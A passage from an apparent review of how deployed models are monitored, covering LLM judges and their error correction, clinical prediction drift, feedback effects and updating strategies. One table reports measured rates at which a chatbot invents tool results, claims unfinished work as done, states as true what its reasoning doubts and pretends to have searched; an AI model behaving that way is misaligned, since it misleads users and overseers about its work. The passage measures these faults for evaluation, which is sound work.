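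The zero therefore describes the whole monitoring system and is weak evidence of what the model could detect. It is also unclear how accurate the judge was, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of its notes were right. They did find that it was better at detecting faults visible in a single message, such as a reply in the wrong language, than faults that involve several messages, such as an item in the cart that nobody ordered. They propose giving the judge the cart's contents before and after each message, adding the missing categories, and letting serious findings fail the check, but they have not yet tested these changes. The program generated many complicated orders, so the share of defects missed could be lower with ordinary customers.

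### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a team knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the true rate of faults from the rate of flags, just as the flu clinic could estimate its share of flu patients under label shift. With the judge in place of the test strip,

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after two epidemiologists who published it in 1978:

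true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 6% of a service's answers. The true fault rate is then (0.06 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03/0.77, or about 3.9%. Of every 1,000 answers, the judge flags 60, of which about 31 are faulty and 29 are flagged by mistake.

The correction matters most when faults are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares scientific reviews by people and AI systems, used a language model to judge whether two reviews made the same criticism. The model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At these values, the formula lowers a raw rate of 6% to 3.3% but leaves a raw rate of 20% at 20%, because false flags and misses balance at that rate. The paper reports the same pattern, with the largest corrections at raw rates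 between 5% and 8%.

A team has to estimate the judge's two error rates from a sample that people have graded, and a small error in the specificity estimate can change the corrected rate a lot. With 200 good answers in that sample, a measured specificity of 97% is barely distinguishable from 95% or 99%. In the example, the true rate of faulty answers would be 1.3% if specificity were 95% and 6.3% if it were 99%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to narrow it by choosing how many good and faulty answers to label. The best ratio in this example is about ten good answers for every faulty one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction formula becomes unstable if the judge is weak. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds the condition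 that the judge must be more likely to flag a faulty output than a good one.

The correction fails completely for the ordering agent, as any correction would, because the check flagged no defects. The numerator is then specificity − 1, which is zero or negative, so the estimated defect rate is at most zero, although people had confirmed 23 defects.

A less obvious failure occurs when the judge changes. Suppose its specificity falls from 97% to 95% while the service's rate of faulty answers stays at 3.9%. The judge now flags 0.80 × 3.9% + 0.05 × 96.1%, or about 7.9%, of answers, which is a third more than before. If the team corrects for the judge's errors using the old specificity, the estimated fault rate rises from 3.9% to 6.4%. Both increases look like degradation, although the service hasn't changed.

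### Checking the judge with a small human sample

*Prediction-powered inference* protects against this by combining the judge's many verdicts with a small number of human ones. Each month, people grade a random sample of that month's outputs, and the judge grades both the sample and everything else. In the form that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* uses, the estimate is

human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate in the sample).

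The number λ sets how much weight the judge's verdicts get in the estimate. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human grades. Suppose that after the drop in specificity, the judge flags 7.9% of 20,000 answers. People grade a random sample of 500 of the 20,000 and find 20 faulty, or 4.0%, while the judge flags 41 of the same 500, or 8.2%. With λ = 0.4, the estimate is 4.0 + 0.4 × (7.9 − 8.2), or 3.9%. The judge's extra false flags raise both of its rates equally, so they cancel out.

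The judge makes the estimate more precise. In this example, the 500 human labels alone would give a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Adding the judge reduces it to about 1.4, as if people had graded 700 answers. Setting λ = 1 would give this noisy judge too much weight and make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone, so the method sets λ from the data. If the judge were the ordering agent's silent check, both of its rates would be zero and the estimate would equal the human rate.

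A team that compared the two sets of grades for the sample every month would probably also notice the change in the judge. Of the roughly 480 good answers in the sample, a judge with 97% specificity would wrongly flag about 14, and one with 95% specificity would wrongly flag about 24.

The method assumes that the human grades are right. When two people independently examined 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9 (kappa = 0.61). An estimate based on either person's grades alone would probably have been too low.

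### Several models that repeat the task

Another design uses several independently trained models instead of a rubric. They do the same job as the monitored model, and their agreement with its answer is taken as a sign of confidence. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor, the *Ensembled Monitoring Model*, for software that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans. It needs only the scans and the software's yes-or-no answers, so a hospital can use it with commercial products whose inner workings are secret.

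The researchers trained five networks on 18,370 public scans to monitor a commercial product that detects haemorrhages. They tested the monitor on 2,919 scans from their own institution, 45% of which showed a haemorrhage. The product was right on 80% of these scans overall, on 91% of those where all five networks agreed with it, and on 65% of those where at least one disagreed.

| | Product right | Product wrong |
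|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

Treating every disagreement as a warning would catch 77% of the product's errors, but it would send 45% of the scans for extra review. Fang and colleagues therefore used stricter rules. They advised reduced confidence in a positive result if at most two networks agreed with it, and in a negative result only if none did. They then recalculated the benefit for different proportions of patients with a haemorrhage.

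| Patients with haemorrhage | Positive results: gain in accuracy | Positive results: false alarms | Negative results: gain in accuracy | Negative results: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The gains are relative, so a rise in accuracy from 50% to 69% would count as 38%. They are also upper limits, because they assume that a radiologist corrects every error the monitor flags. In a clinic where haemorrhages are rare, monitoring negative results leads to more unnecessary reviews than corrections, so a hospital has to set the thresholds for its own patients. Fang and colleagues suggest that a change in agreement over weeks or months could also reveal degradation, but they did not test this.

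The main weakness of the design is that all five networks can repeat the product's mistake, as they did for 138 of its 592 errors (23%). If each network were wrong on 20% of scans and their errors were independent, all five would repeat a given mistake once in 3,125 times, so probably not once among the 592. Most of the 138 scans showed tiny haemorrhages or features that look like bleeding. Such cases are hard for any network trained on similar data, and full agreement could give a radiologist false confidence in the product's result.

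Radiologists' reports offer a more independent comparison. A language model can extract the findings from each report so that software can compare them with an AI product's output. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* found that, on 650 scans, the AI system and the reports agreed on the presence, number, size and location of nodules in only 16%. In 52%, the discrepancy involved nodules that might need action. A specialist who reviewed the discrepant scans disagreed with the original report in only two. An alarm at every discrepancy would therefore be useless, and a hospital would have to look for changes in the rate of important discrepancies.

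That study measured the disagreements, not how accurately a language model could find them. If the model misreads a report, its mistake looks like an error by the product. Mistakes in the reports cause the same problem, and language models may miss them. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) tested two general models on radiology reports without giving them examples, and reported the result in their title, *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*.

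### Evaluations built from production traffic

A company can also use LLM judges to test a new version on recent real requests before releasing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They took each conversation up to a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another language model graded the reply for 20 kinds of fault, several of which concern ordinary quality. After the release, they applied the same graders to live traffic and compared the results with the forecasts from the simulation. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts after the release but before looking at the live results.

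| Fault, per 100,000 replies | Previous model, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claims to have finished work that it has not | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Presents as true what its own reasoning doubts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Uses the web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

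The method forecast the threefold rise in misstated tool results almost exactly, but its forecast for the browser fault was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live product. They estimate that without these differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

For 11 of the 20 kinds of fault, the simulation predicted the rate more accurately than simply assuming it would stay the same. It did not beat that assumption on the researchers' main measure of average accuracy. It did better on large changes, and was closer for eight of the 11 rates that rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. These cases are the important ones for a team that wants to know whether a new version will make a particular fault more common.

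The comparison tests the forecast more than it tests the graders. The same graders produced both the forecast and the live figure, so a systematic grading error could make the two agree. Graders must also have extremely high specificity when faults are this rare. If a fault occurs 35 times in 100,000 replies, a grader with 99.9% specificity would also wrongly flag about 100 fault-free replies. OpenAI had validated the graders beforehand, but Williams and colleagues still describe the published rates as outputs of a possibly imperfect measurement procedure.

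In the same data, the rate of the typical kind of fault varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes in OpenAI's standing instructions to the model may explain some of the weekly variation. A team that compares one week before an update with one week after it could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the update.

### Shared blind spots, changing judges, cost and privacy

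The Mayo Clinic's judge and the assistant it grades both run on the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may misinterpret a guideline in the same way. Collaco and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the judge a separate collection of approved clinical guidance. The physicians' grades also show how much the judge missed, whatever the reason, but only for the kinds of mistake that occurred during the study.

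Using a different company's model as the judge may not be enough to avoid bias. All the judges that Pakull and colleagues tested were biased towards machine-written discharge summaries, and the model that wrote the summaries was not the most biased. Another common proposal is a *jury*, which combines the verdicts of several models. The medical benchmark *MedHELM* (2025) compared its jury with 20 clinicians. According to Pakull and colleagues, the jury agreed moderately with the clinicians, slightly more than the clinicians agreed with each other, but a jury brought no measurable gain in Pakull and colleagues' own audit.

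People need to check some of the outputs that the judge model passed. If 1% of those are faulty, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty output. Reviewers who check only low-confidence verdicts could keep missing these faults as long as the model passes them with high confidence.

Changes to the judge are easier to control. A provider may update the underlying model, or the team may rewrite the prompt. In the German audit, adding worked examples to the prompt raised one model's sensitivity to errors by 17 points and lowered another's by 15. A team can keep the same prompt and, where the provider allows it, the same model version. When either changes, the team can rerun the judge on a stored set of human-graded outputs. It can also regrade old outputs so that one judge covers the whole period, as OpenAI did when it recalculated GPT-5's rates on its older tests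 after changing its graders. The team still needs fresh human grades to check whether an unchanged judge has become less accurate on new kinds of output, which the stored set doesn't cover.

Those grades are the main expense, since 500 a month at ten minutes each take about 83 hours of expert time. A small service could grade fewer cases and combine several months of results, but it would detect problems more slowly. Ensembles require more work at the start because someone must label thousands of training cases, although Fang and colleagues found little benefit from using more than about 10,000 scans.

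Privacy rules limit which judge a team can use and which outputs it can grade. Pakull and colleagues tested only open-weight models because European data protection law restricts sending patients' information to outside servers. A hospital can avoid sending data out by running a judge on its own servers, but it has to validate that model and can't rely on results for a larger commercial one. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations whose owners allowed it. It also excluded business customers, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files, so its rates may not hold for them. A business customer has to grade a sample of outputs itself to learn how often the model fails on its documents.

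## Long-term observation of systems in use

Experiments don't show how fast live systems get worse or what tends to change before they do. Kopanitsa studied both questions using the records of four clinical systems, including the one that predicts transfers to intensive care.

### Four clinical systems over two years

All four systems had met their acceptance criteria before release. For 18 to 24 months afterwards, nobody changed their parameters, inputs, thresholds or intended use. Each system made between 68,000 and 1,240,000 predictions, which Kopanitsa scored against labels from routine hospital records. The table compares validation before release with the first six months of use and the period after that.

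| System and what it predicts | AUROC: validation | First 6 months | Later | Slope: validation | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
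| D: poor outcome within 30 days, from CT and MR images | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In A and B, calibration got worse first. The calibration slope fell below 1, which means the predictions were too extreme. During the first six months, A's AUROC fell by 0.01, which could be chance, while its calibration slope fell by 0.13, well outside the margin of error. A team that monitored only AUROC would have seen little wrong in that time.

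System D had the largest drop in AUROC of the four systems (0.07) and the smallest drop in calibration slope (0.14). Recalibration with recent labels could have corrected much of the error in A's probabilities, but it could not have restored D's ranking. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration generally deteriorates earlier than ranking. The evidence comes mostly from A and B, because the confidence intervals for the slopes of C and D in the first six months still overlap those from validation.

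Some of the first drop may be due to luck in validation rather than degradation. Hospitals release models that did well in validation, and a model can do well partly by luck, so its score in use will probably be slightly lower even if nothing changes. Luck can't explain why the scores kept falling after the sixth month.

The calibration intercepts also fell, to −0.36 for A and −0.41 for B, but Kopanitsa does not specify how they were estimated, so we can't tell from them whether the ward team's list had become too long or too short. If the slope was fixed at 1, A's predictions had become too high on average. If the intercept and slope were estimated together, a patient with a predicted risk of 9%, about the average for this system, really had a risk of about 12%, so predictions for typical patients had become too low.

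The study also excluded systems whose developers retrained them or changed their thresholds during the period. Its results therefore apply to unmaintained systems, and a sample of four in one organisation can't show how common such declines are. Kopanitsa cites Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, as evidence that clinical models can lose both calibration and ranking ability within one institution even when its patients change little.

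### What changed along with calibration

Kopanitsa next looked for measures that rose in the months when the calibration slope fell. The results are standardised regression coefficients. A coefficient of −0.42 for missing inputs means the slope was 0.42 standard deviations lower when the share of missing inputs was one standard deviation higher, with the other measures held constant.

| System | Typical label lag | Missing inputs | Data delays | Change in which inputs were available | Frequency of the outcome | Patient demographics |
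|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3 days | −0.42 | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| B | 3–14 days | −0.38 | −0.27 | −0.34 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| C | 2–8 weeks | −0.24 | −0.08 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| D | 7–30 days | −0.21 | −0.23 | −0.37 | −0.08 | −0.06 |

All the coefficients for demographics, C's coefficient for delays, and the coefficients for outcome frequency in C and D are small enough to be due to chance. In A and B, missing inputs increased most for recent vital signs, pending blood results and forms that staff had not yet completed.

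The pattern held whichever system Kopanitsa left out of the pooled data. Telemetry added 21 to 28 percentage points to the share of variation in performance that the regression explained, and measures of the patient population added 5 to 7 points.

The analysis still has little data. A system followed for two years provides 24 monthly figures, and neighbouring months resemble each other. Missing inputs rose over the study while calibration declined, and any two quantities that trend over time will appear related. The pooled regression included a time term to allow for this, but that term removes only a steady trend.

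A third factor could also have caused both the missing inputs and the poor calibration. On a crowded ward, nurses enter vital signs late and doctors may transfer different patients to intensive care, so the two problems would appear together even if the missing values didn't worsen calibration. The measures of patient mix were also broad, so they could miss a shift toward sicker patients of the same age and sex. Kopanitsa therefore presents the results as associations and warns against reading them as evidence that changes in the population don't matter.

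### How early the warning would have come

According to Kopanitsa, telemetry gave an early indication of trouble, but the hypothesis was that the signals would "precede or co-evolve with" degradation, so simultaneous changes would also confirm it. A signal that changes at the same time as performance is useful only because labels are late, and it saves at most the label lag plus the time needed to collect enough labels. System A's labels arrive within days. System C's take weeks, but missing inputs and delays were less closely associated with calibration in C than in A. The signal was therefore weaker in the system where it would have saved more time. System D is a partial exception, because its labels also take weeks and its calibration was fairly closely associated with changes in which inputs were available.

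Kopanitsa also tested whether telemetry in one interval was associated with performance one or two intervals later. The paper reports that it was, whichever system was left out of the analysis, but gives no coefficients, so readers can't judge how strong the association was or how far in advance it appeared.

The study did not test an alarm. It set no threshold for missing inputs, so it has no detection rate, false-alarm rate or detection delay to compare with those of detectors in controlled experiments. Kopanitsa, the sole author, chose the measures and analysed the records after the event. Others would find the results hard to check because the data is not public and the systems are anonymous. A hospital has good reason to record telemetry, since most of its systems already collect it, but it does not yet have good reason to rely on an alarm based on that telemetry.

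### When a warning prevents the event it predicts

Labels can also mislead once they arrive, because staff act on the predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 50% risk of transfer to intensive care and another 900 a 5% risk. If nobody acts, 50 patients in the first group and 45 in the second go to intensive care, which gives an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration slope of 1.

Now suppose the ward team treats the 100 high-risk patients early and prevents 20 of their 50 transfers. The group's recorded risk is then 30%. The AUROC falls to 0.66 and the slope to 0.71, although the model is as good as before and 20 patients are better off.

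This could account for part of what Kopanitsa observed. Systems A and B, which prompt ward and emergency staff to act, lost the most calibration, and A's slope also ended at 0.71. But the effect should appear as soon as staff begin to act on the warnings. A further decline after six months would mean that staff were acting more often or more effectively over time, or that there was another cause. The rate at which staff acknowledged or overrode alerts was not clearly associated with calibration in either system. Kopanitsa discusses the problem but does not model it.

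A team that mistakes a model's success for degradation can do harm by recalibrating the model. In the example, recalibration would lower the predicted risk of the 100 patients from 50% to 30%. If the ward treats patients early only when their predicted risk is above 40%, it would stop treating this group early and would no longer prevent the 20 transfers.

Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated such effects in 2023, using 130,000 critical-care admissions from hospitals in New York and Boston. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results for three scenarios:

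- Staff use a model that predicts death, and developers then retrain it on the resulting records. After one retraining, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity.
- Staff use a model that predicts kidney injury, and developers later build a new model that predicts death. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, because preventing kidney injury had also prevented some deaths and so altered the records it learned from.
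- Staff use both models at once. Each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

Gotkine (*No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*, 2023) reports that the researchers held sensitivity at 90% when they measured the loss from retraining. The retrained model could therefore still predict nine in ten deaths, but only with more false alarms.

These figures come from a simulation, so they depend on assumptions about how staff respond and how many deaths their response prevents. At least one report of the problem comes from practice. Kopanitsa cites a 2026 paper in which Day and colleagues describe a clinical algorithm whose success had made it harder to retrain.

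In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals keep track of the patients whose care a prediction has influenced. Without such a record, an analyst can't tell whether AUROC fell because treatment succeeded or because the model got worse. A hospital can also run a model silently, so that no one on the ward sees its predictions. The predictions then can't change the labels, but patients don't benefit from them either.

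### Poor from the start, or worse over time

A low score is evidence of degradation only if the same system once scored higher on the same task, measured the same way. The Epic Sepsis Model had no such earlier score when outsiders tested it. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital group between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It generated alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

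Epic's own documents gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic's figure and Michigan's measure different things, so the gap between them does not necessarily show a decline after release. One of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while his team defined sepsis and its onset differently. The model also used antibiotics as an input, although a doctor who prescribes them may already suspect an infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that later tests of this first version elsewhere produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

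In 2022 Epic released a second version that hospitals can fit to their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The second version had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, still only 13% to 26% of the visits the second version flagged involved sepsis. The score threshold needed to catch that share of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. In August 2025 Epic said that 95 organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

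The second version also has a rare record of stability. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it silently on 198,494 visits to a Boston hospital group from March to August 2024 and detected no drift in weekly AUROC (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). But five and a half months is short, and Kopanitsa's systems also showed little change in AUROC over their first six months.

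Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three common definitions of sepsis and got AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. Changing the definition moved the AUROC by up to 0.09, more than any of Kopanitsa's systems lost in up to two years. A hospital that changes its definition of an outcome has to recalculate its earlier results under the new definition before it can tell whether the model has got worse.

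### Where the figure of 91% comes from

The popular claim that 91% of AI models degrade over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). The paper tested models on 32 datasets with several years of dated records, not on deployed systems. It applied four standard types of model to each dataset (a linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) and observed degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset.

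The researchers tested each pair with a *backtest*, which imitates deployment on stored data. They picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and measured the model's error on data from a randomly chosen later time. They divided that error by the error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 means the error had doubled. They ran 20,000 backtests in total.

Fifteen of the datasets contain flight delays at US airports and 11 contain share prices. The other six cover waiting times at four outpatient facilities and the temperature and humidity in Basel. Four-fifths of the pairs concern flights or shares, and these are far from independent, since the same storm can delay flights at many airports and the same market crash can affect all 11 shares. A random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training year, so it can't predict a share price above the highest in that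 year, and its error must grow if the share keeps rising.

The pairs do not represent AI systems in general, and no team maintained the models or acted on their predictions. The 91% therefore isn't the probability that a deployed model will get worse. It also doesn't measure how much worse a model will get, because the cases ranged from gradual decline to sudden failure.

Vela and colleagues chose datasets without abrupt changes, but one neural network still predicted well for a year and then deteriorated sharply. A linear regression on the same data stayed accurate. The absence of sudden changes in the data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will stay accurate, and a simpler model may last longer.

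### Old models that kept most of their ranking ability

Some clinical models have lost performance slowly in backtests. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained one model on each year of Hong Kong hospital data from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2017 data had an AUROC of 0.878, and the one trained on 2008 data had 0.852, a difference of 0.026. The model trained on 2013 data had the highest AUROC, 0.881.

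In other backtests, as in Kopanitsa's Systems A and B, the predicted probabilities became inaccurate first, while the ranking held up. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* tested a model built on 2016 survey data to predict severe tooth loss. By 2024 its AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but it was predicting about 27% more cases than occurred.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. The model had an AUROC of 0.860 on its training data from 2016 and 2017 and averaged 0.875 over the following six years. Over the same period, its average daily error in the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The model could still identify the patients most likely to be admitted, but a manager who added up its probabilities to plan beds would have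 got a less accurate total.

*Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports that the AUROC of a model predicting death after surgery fell by a modest but statistically significant amount in live use. The cause is uncertain because the developers had trained the model on both outpatients and inpatients, while the hospital used it only for inpatients.

### Outside medicine

Comparable records of live systems outside medicine are hard to find. A company that retrains its model every month has no unchanged model to follow and has little reason to publish its error rates. The closest substitutes are again backtests. In *Temporal Generalization* (2025), a model trained once in January 2012 fell further and further behind one updated every month.

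Performance can decline much faster than in the clinical studies. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) includes a classifier that predicts engagement with questions on the Stack Exchange forums. Without retraining, its AUROC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks. An AUROC below 0.5, the level of guessing, means the classifier had begun to rank questions the wrong way round. Poorer inputs alone would only push the AUROC towards 0.5, so the relation between a question and the response to it had probably changed as well.

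*From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) describes a case in which telemetry would have given no useful warning that a model's performance was falling. The model predicts which customers will leave a mobile phone operator, and the researchers tested it on three overlapping six-month periods, each starting a month after the last. In the second period, the model still identified nearly the same share of the customers who left, but its precision at the fixed threshold fell sharply because many more of the customers it flagged stayed. By the third, it no longer met its performance target. No input had more missing values than in the training data, and neither missing values nor a standard index of drift explained the fall in precision. The operator could have detected the fall only by waiting to see which customers left.

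## Intervention studies: whether acting on an alarm restores performance

Once the mobile phone operator had seen which customers left, it would have known that its model had got worse, but not how to fix it. Different faults need different repairs, some of which take an engineer an afternoon while others require thousands of labelled cases.

### The repairs, from cheapest to most expensive

| Repair | New labels needed | What it can mend | What it cannot mend |
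|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the data supply | None | Missing, late or corrupted inputs | Changes in the world |
| Move the decision threshold | Few | Too many or too few alerts | Wrong probabilities, poor ranking |
| Recalibrate | Some | Probabilities that are too high, too low or too extreme | Poor ranking |
| Retrain | Many | Poor ranking, if the inputs still hold enough information | Faulty inputs or labels |
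| Withdraw the model | None | Nothing, but it stops further harm | The loss of the model's help |

Repairing the data supply comes before recalibration or retraining, because both fit the model to whatever data arrives. If the owners of the fitness app retrained its calorie model while weights were arriving in pounds, the new model would fail as soon as an engineer corrected the unit. In hospitals, the evidence that repairing the data restores performance is still indirect. Kopanitsa found that calibration was worse in months with more missing inputs, but nobody supplied the missing values to see whether calibration recovered. A hospital could test this on its own records, because many blood results that are pending when a model runs arrive soon afterwards. An analyst could rerun the model on the same patients with those results included and score both sets of predictions.

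Moving the threshold changes only who gets an alert. In the earlier example with a calibration slope of 0.7, a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a prediction of 4.2%. Lowering the ward's threshold from 10% to 4.2% would produce alerts for the right patients, but their predicted probabilities would still be wrong.

Recalibration corrects the predicted probabilities, and sometimes a new intercept is enough. Under label shift, Bayes' rule multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, so the correction adds a constant to the log-odds. In the clinic's flu epidemic, the overall odds of flu rose from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of 3.86. Adding ln 3.86, or 1.35, to each patient's log-odds turns October's prediction of 47% for a coloured strip into the correct 77%.

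*Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* tested a model on outside data from real patients. The calibration intercept was 0.361, so a predicted risk of 10% meant an actual risk of about 14%. Recalibration reduced the intercept to 0.057 and the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 3.0 to 0.8 percentage points.

This repair suits models that still rank patients well. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes several models of kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals, built on patients from 2003 and tested on patients up to 2012. Their AUROC stayed around 0.75, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. The paper also describes EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery. Over ten years, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

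Retraining re-estimates the relations between inputs and outcome, so it can restore ranking after concept drift. *Learning from drops*, a paper on cancer diagnostics, notes that such extensive revision may be necessary when those relations have changed substantially. But retraining requires estimating many more quantities than an intercept and a slope, often from only a few recent cases.

Withdrawing a model takes minutes, but users lose any benefit it still provided. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a widely used sepsis alert could not adapt to the change in patients and had to be switched off, according to a brief second-hand account in *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*.

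### On a schedule or after an alarm

*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* notes that the developers of QRISK, a British score for the risk of heart disease and stroke, update it every year. Updating on a schedule is easy to plan and needs no detector. However, a model can go wrong the day after an update and stay wrong until the next one, and every unnecessary refit risks making it worse.

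Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, developed a test for choosing how to update a model. The test compares several options on recent labelled cases, from no change to a complete refit, and recommends the simplest one that doesn't sacrifice accuracy. In simulations, it generally recommended a new intercept when the outcome had become more or less common, and a refit when the relation between inputs and outcome had changed. With only a few recent cases, it sometimes recommended too simple an option.

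*Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols* (2019) applied a test of this kind to models that predict death in hospital patients, and compared the results with never updating the models and with refitting them every year. The test mostly recommended occasional recalibration. Following it gave better-calibrated predictions than either alternative, even though yearly refitting took more work.

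Somebody still has to decide when to run the test. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, therefore built an alarm, which works roughly as follows:

1. After each new label, adjust a curve that relates predicted risk to observed risk.
2. Record how far the prediction was from the curve.
3. Compare the older and newer gaps within a window of recent cases.
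4. If the newer gaps are clearly larger, raise the alarm and drop the older cases from the window.

The cases left in the window can then be used for the update. In simulations, most of them dated from after the drift began, so a model fitted to them would learn mainly from the new conditions. But the alarm depends on labels, so it can't go off until at least one label lag after the change.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used an alarm on models for COVID-19 patients in New York City. The alarm checked calibration in a sliding window of 2,000 patients, advancing 500 at a time, and triggered an update when miscalibration passed a threshold. All three types of model did better than their original versions throughout the waves of the pandemic. Updating therefore helped, but a fixed schedule might have worked just as well. Periodic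 refitting did reduce the drift of a kidney-injury model in Xu, Liu and Li's (2025) *Strategies to Mitigate Model Drift of a Machine Learning Prediction Model*, which used 150,373 hospital admissions.

The best interval between updates also depends on the type of update. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* tested five updating policies on survival data for lung-transplant patients from 2010 to 2015. With quarterly updates, recalibration gave better Brier scores than not updating the model, while the small gain from a full refit could have been due to chance. Refitting performed better at longer intervals, when more new cases had accumulated, while recalibration tended to perform slightly worse. With two years between updates, the difference between the two methods was no longer statistically significant.

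### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Alarms that need labels are of little use when labels arrive slowly. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested an alarm that does not need labels. The study used the records of 143,049 patients in the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to August 2020. Its model predicted every day whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks.

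The researchers trained the model on data up to 2018 and then replayed March 2019 to August 2020 day by day. The alarm used maximum mean discrepancy to compare the model's outputs for the latest 14 days with those for a reference group. After an alarm, the researchers trained the model further on recent patients. This step needed labels, so the method speeds up detection, but the repair still has to wait for labels.

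Updating after an alarm gave better results than updating at fixed intervals, but the comparison doesn't isolate the alarm's effect. The fixed intervals ranged from 7 to 60 days, while the best version with an alarm updated every 120 days, so some of its advantage may have come from updating less often, as with the lung-transplant models. The researchers also seem to have tuned the alarm on the same 18 months they used to measure its benefit.

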